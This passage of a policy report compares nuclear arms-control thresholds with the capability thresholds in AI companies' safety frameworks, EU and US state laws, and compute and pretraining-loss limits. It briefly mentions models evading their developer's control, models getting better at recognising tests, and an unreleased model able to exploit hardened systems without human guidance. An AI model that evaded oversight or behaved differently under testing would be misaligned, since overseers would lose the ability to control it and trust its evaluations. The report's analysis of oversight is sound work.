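The Office suggested lowering the threshold in stages. Governments would begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, while building a monitoring network designed for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. As the network produced data, they would lower the limit to whatever level they could verify. A cheater might muffle a small bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, but the Office did not consider this method credible above 10 kilotons.

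### A bomb's worth of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for the time needed to respond when it sets its targets. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and they plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

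Each material also has a timeliness goal based on how long a country would need to turn it into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is fresh. The goal is three months if the material is in spent fuel, which requires chemical processing first, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Critics have long called the IAEA's quantities too large. The plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in the 1990s that skilled designers could build a bomb with far less. The IAEA's figure includes losses during manufacture and is meant for a first bomb built by a country without experience. It has hardly changed in decades, partly because a lower figure would mean more inspections everywhere.

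In a large plant, inspectors may be unable to measure plutonium precisely enough to detect the loss of even the current significant quantity, 8 kg. If a plant processes 8 tonnes a year and its instruments are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals and surprise visits, which can reveal a removal even when the accounts show no gap. The threshold remains useful as a goal for planning inspections, even where measurements alone cannot show that a country has crossed it.

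### Iran and the one-year rule

In 2015 Iran and six world powers set limits on Iran's nuclear program by working backwards from a "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal. The United States wanted a breakout time of at least a year. The estimate before the deal was two or three months.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If x is the fraction of uranium-235, then for quantities P of product, W of waste and F of feed,

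SWU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

A bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 90% weighs about 28 kg. Making it from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3% uranium-235, takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. If each produces 0.9 SWU a year, they would take about 14 months to make enough for a bomb.

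Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Using that stock first reduces the total to about 4,400 SWU and the time to just under a year. With an unlimited stock at 3.67%, the same centrifuges would need less than four months. The stockpile cap therefore mattered at least as much as the number of centrifuges, which got more public attention.

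The official calculations were more detailed, but this simple version shows how a political aim, having a year to respond, could become numbers that an inspector can check. Breakout time includes producing the material for a weapon but not building the weapon, and it is of little use for assessing a plant hidden from inspectors.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran exceeded the caps on stockpile and enrichment in July 2019, then began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. It also restricted inspectors' access. When Israel attacked in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. A significant quantity at that level is about 42 kg, so the stockpile was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. American strikes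 followed, and inspectors could no longer account for the stockpile.

For several years the inspectors had reported each crossing promptly, in numbers that few people disputed, but the bargain that gave Iran a reason to stay below the line failed. The deal set an unusually strong penalty for an Iranian breach: UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. They did return in September 2025. The deal had no comparable penalty to deter the United States from leaving.

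### Ships that weighed what their owners declared

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 relied much more on trust. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000, measured with the ship complete and ready for sea, including crew and ammunition but not fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel avoided penalizing navies that had to cross oceans. But the treaty gave no country the right to board another's warships to check their weight.

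Navies first looked for gaps in the wording. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count toward a country's total, so Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay under that limit. The next naval treaty closed the gap before the ship was finished. The United States was allowed two large carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, and it justified about 3,000 more tons on each by citing a clause on protecting existing ships from air and submarine attack. Some governments later gave false figures. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced nearly 42,000.

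Few cruisers had been anywhere near 10,000 tons before the treaty made that the limit, but afterward the major navies all began building up to it. Their competition shifted from battleships to the largest ships they could still build freely. Even so, the treaty halted an expensive battleship race for more than a decade, which suggests that a limit can be worth having despite some marginal cheating.

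### Syria and the lines people can see

In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria that he would change his calculus if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not say how many weapons would count, what evidence he would need or what he would do.

These gaps mattered the following spring, when reports of small attacks appeared. In April 2013 the White House said that intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it was more certain, and it promised military support to the rebels. On 21 August an attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count. Obama said he favoured a military strike but would first seek approval from Congress, where he was likely to lose the vote.

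Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by the middle of 2014. The threat of force probably helped, and air strikes could hardly have destroyed as much. But Syria had not given up everything, and in 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Critics and defenders of Obama still disagree about whether the episode was a failure of deterrence or an unplanned success. The warning had left him free to choose his response, but the Syrian government could also guess from it that small attacks would go unpunished.

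The economist Thomas Schelling had explained decades earlier why a vaguer limit on gas would be harder to keep than a total ban. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that people who cannot negotiate freely tend to settle on a solution that stands out to everyone, which he called a focal point. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he applied the idea to war. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivers, borders and the first use of a nuclear weapon stand out in the same way.

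Obama's phrase took one of the clearest lines in warfare and made it a matter of degree. The 150-kiloton limit, by contrast, became a clear line even though nothing had made 150 stand out from 75 or 100. Once both leaders had signed, it was the only figure either side could expect the other to observe, which may help explain why they kept to it for 14 years without the agreed verification.

### How far the analogy goes

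Arms control offers some useful counting rules for AI. The test-site rule worked because officials only had to establish where an explosion took place. An AI agreement could similarly treat a model as deployed if a company's staff can use it, whatever the company calls it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restricts missile exports, has a rule even closer to a capability red line. Its strictest controls cover missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and officials must consider how far a missile would fly with a lighter load, so an exporter cannot avoid the controls by advertising a heavier load and a shorter range. Testers could likewise judge a model by the most it can do with good tools, however its developer sells it.

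Buffers also carry over to AI, where it makes sense to express them in time. Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs a month to analyse the results, and its government needs two months to act. The warning level should then be at least six months of progress below the red line. The same reasoning is behind the IAEA's timeliness goals and the one-year breakout time for Iran. Forecasting six months of AI progress is much harder than calculating a centrifuge's output, so the margin would have to be generous.

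The Nevada and Kazakhstan experiments are a good precedent for cooperative measurement. Two governments that distrust each other's AI tests could run both sets of tests on the same model and find out how much of their disagreement comes from the method. They may have to do so confidentially. In the nuclear case, the United States refused to publish the Soviet yield data even though Moscow had given permission, so independent scientists could not use most of it to check the curves.

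Calibration requires a true value to compare estimates with. A nuclear explosion has a true yield, which scientists can determine from radioactive debris or the shock wave even when seismologists disagree. A model's skill at helping with a biological weapon has no comparable true value, because it depends on who is using the model, with what tools and for which task. Trials with human volunteers are also slower and less exact than measuring an explosion's yield with a cable in a borehole. Finally, a model can gain a dangerous ability during training without any signal that outsiders could detect, whereas instruments around the world register an explosion well above 10 kilotons.

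A bigger difference is that models can be copied. Before the Iran deal took full effect, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and no longer had it. A developer that hands over or deletes a model may still have another copy, and a thief can copy a model while leaving the original in place. Inspectors therefore cannot tally models as they tally kilograms of uranium. Stockpile limits have no direct counterpart for finished models, though they may have one for the chips that train and run them.

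Finally, the rock under Kazakhstan did not change while scientists argued about it, so a correction that was right in 1977 was still right in 1990. An AI test may become much less informative within months, as developers train on similar problems or give models better tools. The test ban took 16 years to go from signature to a working verification protocol. Even if an AI agreement took only two years, it would need a way to replace its tests without renegotiating the red line.

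## The thresholds in company frameworks and in law

Two governments signed the 150-kiloton limit, but no government has set a comparable numerical limit on what an AI model may be able to do. The thresholds in use come from developers' own policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Legislators have mostly told companies to write such thresholds rather than set them in law.

### Three developers' wording

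Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The most relevant amendment here, made in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the old thresholds in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards for a model from research through internal use to public release.

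Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still quoted that version in July 2026.

| | Known biological or chemical weapons | New biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | No threshold |
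| OpenAI | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No separate level | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

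The companies also differ in the other parts of a red line.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Uplift to a described kind of team | Biology: mostly uplift. Cyber: capability | Outcome: the extra harm that uplift leads to |
| Baseline | New weapons: the best AI models of 2023. Known weapons: none named | Biology, High: tools available in 2021. Cyber: none | Cyber: a world without generative AI |
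| Measuring procedure | Tests chosen at the time and explained in a risk report every three to six months | Automated tests, followed by closer studies | Regular tests with alert levels below the threshold |
| Consequence | Protections at least as strong as the present ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them | A reviewed safety argument before release, and a recommended level of security |
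| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All of these thresholds are standards rather than rules, because their values depend on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe". The company that wrote each threshold also applies it.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks comes closest to a rule, since it describes feats that a tester could watch a model perform. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached this level. Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach it.

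There the company described the level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework is stricter, requiring exploits "of all severity levels", in critical systems, without any human intervention. The later description may only be a plain-language summary, but a second testing team would need to know which wording to apply, because a model that needs a person's help twice in a long attack would meet the later one and arguably fail the original.

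Anthropic is more specific about who receives the help. For known weapons, they are people with something like an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, the user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the line if it would enable that team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

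This is clearer than "significantly help" because it specifies what the model has to replace. But it is almost impossible to test directly, since nobody could responsibly give a well-funded team the model and ask it to build the weapon. Anthropic has to infer the answer from safer tasks, and experts could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same results.

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to less than one might expect, because it separates its own promises from its recommendations for the whole industry. At both weapons thresholds, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include automated filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and defences against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this among the commitments that hold whatever competitors do. For new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers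 be able to hold off even well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to achieve this alone.

The policy contains no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic left the question open in 2025 and dropped the category in the 2026 rewrite. The company still blocks most cybersecurity tasks on its generally available models, and vetted professionals can apply for looser limits at three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These filters may well do more good than a vague threshold would, but outsiders cannot point to a level of ability in the policy that requires the company to keep them.

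### Compared with what?

An uplift threshold needs a baseline, because uplift is a difference. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 30% with the best models of 2023 and 50% with last year's models. If a new model raises the figure to 55%, its uplift is 45 percentage points against the 2021 baseline, 25 against the 2023 baseline and 5 against last year's.

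OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a company can compare each model with the one before and find that none adds much, even when the total increase is large. Anthropic names no baseline for known weapons, so what counts as "help" with them could change as other tools improve.

With a fixed baseline, testers will find it harder each year to recruit volunteers whose habits and search tools resemble those of 2021. They may have to rely on old results, or on people who agree not to use tools they now use every day.

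### One model, two verdicts

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, and conclude that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

For example, a model that can break into a reasonably well-defended company network from start to finish without help would reach OpenAI's High level as soon as it did this reliably in a test, even if it had never harmed anyone. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it also matters what attackers would achieve with the model that they would not achieve without generative AI.

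Suppose criminals without AI succeed in 1,000 such attacks a year, each costing victims an average of $200,000. If the model enables 500 more, the extra harm is $100 million a year. Google DeepMind does not say how much harm is "severe", but if the threshold were $1 billion a year, the model would be well below it. If instead the developer let anyone download the model and successful attacks rose to 7,000 a year, the extra harm would be $1.2 billion, above the threshold.

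The two companies' thresholds still address roughly the same danger, and Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is feasible at this level. They don't yet think one is feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. Until there is a common minimum, an announcement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold doesn't reliably show which company's model is more dangerous.

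### Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Meta's 2025 framework starts from outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a large corporate network that follows best security practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote Meta's condition that the model must "uniquely enable" such a scenario. Meta assesses this by combining a written account of how the attack would unfold with tests of the skills it needs, and commits to stopping development if its mitigations fail. Because the condition compares the model with whatever else exists, the baseline changes as other models are released. If a rival has already released a model that makes the attack possible, Meta's own model no longer uniquely enables it.

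xAI's 2025 framework has an unusually definite value: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That is a statement about outcomes, and it leaves open which test result would show that a model could cause them. The consequence is much less definite. The company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if it judges the risk material and unjustifiable. OpenAI's halt has the opposite weakness.

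In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. Its red lines mark intolerable risk, and crossing one should lead developers to suspend development or deployment. The two organisations measure models with tests that they can run on other developers' models, and in their 2025 tests no recent model had crossed a red line.

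The two-line design matches the early-warning levels that the experts in London wanted. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) classifies the document as an independent proposal rather than a government one, so the document is binding on Chinese developers only if they adopt it.

### How twelve frameworks score

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in 2025. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine specified how often to test, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability. The format has therefore spread, but these counts include thresholds whether or not anyone could measure them.

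Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much each company had committed to. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each company on every criterion, using a seven-step scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each area, and two others then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

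Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The companies scored poorly on quantified thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating in numbers what would show that a model had become dangerous. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can bypass them. None stated the probability of severe harm it was willing to accept.

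Scores for independent oversight were little better. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be natural in such a young field. This explains the missing numbers better than the missing oversight, since a developer can appoint an internal auditor without a better biology test. A framework that combined the best existing provisions would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. On governance it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so at least one company has already written a good version of most governance provisions.

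The scores have limits. They measure what companies wrote, not what they do. xAI, for example, released a model without publishing the test results it had promised. A precise threshold would score well even if it were set far too high. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The evaluation covers Anthropic's 2025 policy, so Anthropic's first place does not apply to the rewritten version.

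### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act sets an unusual capability threshold, which rises as the most advanced models improve. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model trained with more than the Act's compute figure is presumed to meet this test. The threshold determines which developers have extra duties, such as testing their models, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, but it does not define a level of ability that would be too dangerous.

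Under the Act's code of practice, companies set these thresholds themselves. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework. In it they define "tiers" of risk for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can already do. Signatories must also explain why the risk at each tier would be acceptable, and they may go ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable.

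Most published frameworks do not meet the "measurable" requirement. The code lets the company choose the threshold value, but the AI Office can question it, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to cover significant effects on the European market from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

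California took the opposite approach in SB 53, in force since January 2026, which sets numerical thresholds for harm but doesn't specify how capable a model must be. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

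The oversight condition seems to leave a gap. If a criminal directs a model through each stage of a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage, a person is overseeing the conduct, so the attack appears to fall outside the definition. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold would both cover a model that makes such attacks much easier.

Large developers in California must publish and follow a framework. It must describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do when it could. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.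 A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million minimum.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, as Anterola and colleagues report. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators first passed would have set a line in law, in the form of a standard, by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated a text much closer to California's, without that ban.

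Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two state laws but adds independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws require companies to set their own capability thresholds, and none specifies a test or a score.

Companies' definitions of catastrophe often require much greater harm than California's does. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI calls harm severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. An accident that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but might not meet either company's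 own definition. To learn what a developer has promised about such an accident, a reader therefore needs the compliance document as well as the better-known policy.

### Why developers avoid numbers

Anthropic no longer specifies its evaluations in advance, mainly because tests go out of date. In 2024 it concluded that fixed tests could miss new dangers, or could indicate danger well before a model was dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. It now writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

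Anthropic's early experience with numbers supports this. The first version of its policy required a safety buffer, so that testers would notice a dangerous ability before training had scaled up sixfold. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, so the sixfold figure added little beyond an appearance of precision. It had also promised full evaluations every three months, but it missed the deadline once by three days and found that the schedule encouraged rushed work.

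Other developers point to the state of the science. Cohere excludes some dangers from its framework because it considers the research on them immature. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* warns that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation. Anthropic, too, now asks for "a strong argument" instead of a fixed list of safeguards, which is a further move towards standards. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it would prefer third parties to judge.

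These are good reasons not to write a particular test into a policy meant to last for years, but weaker reasons not to commit to a number before testing a particular model. A developer could publish the tests it is about to run and the results that would count as crossing the threshold. The number would have to remain useful for only a few weeks, because the developer could choose better tests for the next model.

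Companies may also keep their thresholds vague to limit their legal exposure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create liability. Suppose a company writes that it will not release a model without extra safeguards if novices do at least 20 percentage points better with it, and then releases one without those safeguards when the improvement is 22 points. It has plainly broken its own framework, and California can fine it. A company that wrote "significantly better" could release the same model and argue that the improvement wasn't significant. Laws that punish developers for breaking their own promises, without saying how precise the promises must be, give developers a reason to keep the wording vague. The European code's demand for measurable tiers could counteract this if the AI Office rejects frameworks that don't meet it.

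## Training compute and pretraining loss as thresholds

Developers avoid putting numbers in their frameworks partly because tests of dangerous abilities go out of date quickly. Training compute and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, are already numerical and require no such test. Legislators have adopted training compute as a threshold, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared limits in November 2026.

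### Why legislators count operations

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The higher figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025.

Compute is easy to count. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly

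operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the American threshold. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so legal duties can begin before the model is finished. Under the European Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold.

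A large training run is also hard to hide. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, drawing roughly 40 megawatts with cooling, and the developer would need suppliers for both the chips and the power. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only about 2,900 chips over the same period.

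The laws differ in what they count. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer in the example used another 10<sup>25</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> and cross the threshold. Unlike California's definition, a recital in the European Act also mentions operations used to generate synthetic data, such as training text written by another model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to produce such text and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train on it. The European total is 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but in California the developer could argue that its total is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither law counts the operations a model performs once people are using it, although many models give better answers when they reason for longer.

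### How much a fixed figure lets through

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). In California, a developer must publish a risk summary only for new models above the threshold, so it could release its most capable model without publishing one. Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, 机器之心 reports.

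The main reason for the drift is that developers get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations achieves after two years what would have taken 36 times as many at the start, or 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. After two years, a fixed compute threshold therefore allows extra progress equal to about five-sixths of the step between those two models on a logarithmic scale.

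The same gain makes the threshold easier to evade. An ability that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train takes about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later, so a developer needs about 800 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 29,000. Lowering the American threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would offset only about 15 months of progress.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. At threefold a year, the two-year factor would be 9, and at tenfold it would be 100. The gain also depends on the size of the run, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. A rate estimated from the largest runs may therefore overstate a small developer's gain.

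Officials can correct for some of this. The European Commission can change the compute threshold, and it can use other grounds to designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A compute threshold is still an easy way to decide which developers to examine, as long as someone keeps lowering it. But it makes a poor red line, because two models trained two years apart with the same compute can have very different abilities.

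Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. This is a reason to consider a company's total compute as well as the compute used for each model.

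### What log-perplexity measures

Pretraining loss is closer to ability, since it measures what the model learned and not what the developer spent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

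L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)

L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, the three terms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

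In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for measuring pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. Better prediction should therefore improve many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, while loss can keep falling. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when it is easier to stop developing the model.

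OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of unseen data from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These small differences are averages over every token. The formula e<sup>−L</sup> converts a loss L into a typical probability for the correct token, which rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

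### Pachocki's common limits

Extrapolating from this record, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well and models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

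The proposal specifies a quantity and a consequence. But Pachocki did not set the first limit at 0.70 or any other value, or say who would judge whether developers had reached the milestone.

Developers may not have long to settle this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. From that level, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the recent rate, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the old rate.

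The recent rate comes from less than a year of data, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the acceleration as roughly four to ten times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that the published series may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Newer models may also train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download and found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference to his main result.

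### Why raw losses don't compare

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. If a minimum loss of 0.70 were applied directly to every company's models, Claude 1 would breach it by a wide margin, while the vastly more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, would be allowed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

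Part of the difference comes from tokens. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim. Shorter fragments are easier to guess, especially in the middle of a word, so the average loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the whole text no better. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

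Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 1.6 and averages 3 bytes. The first gets 2.0 / (0.693 × 4), or 0.72 bits per byte, and the second gets 1.6 / (0.693 × 3), or 0.77. The first model is therefore the better predictor, despite its higher loss per token. On a text of 12,000 bytes, it makes 3,000 predictions with a total loss of 6,000, while the second makes 4,000 predictions with a total loss of 6,400.

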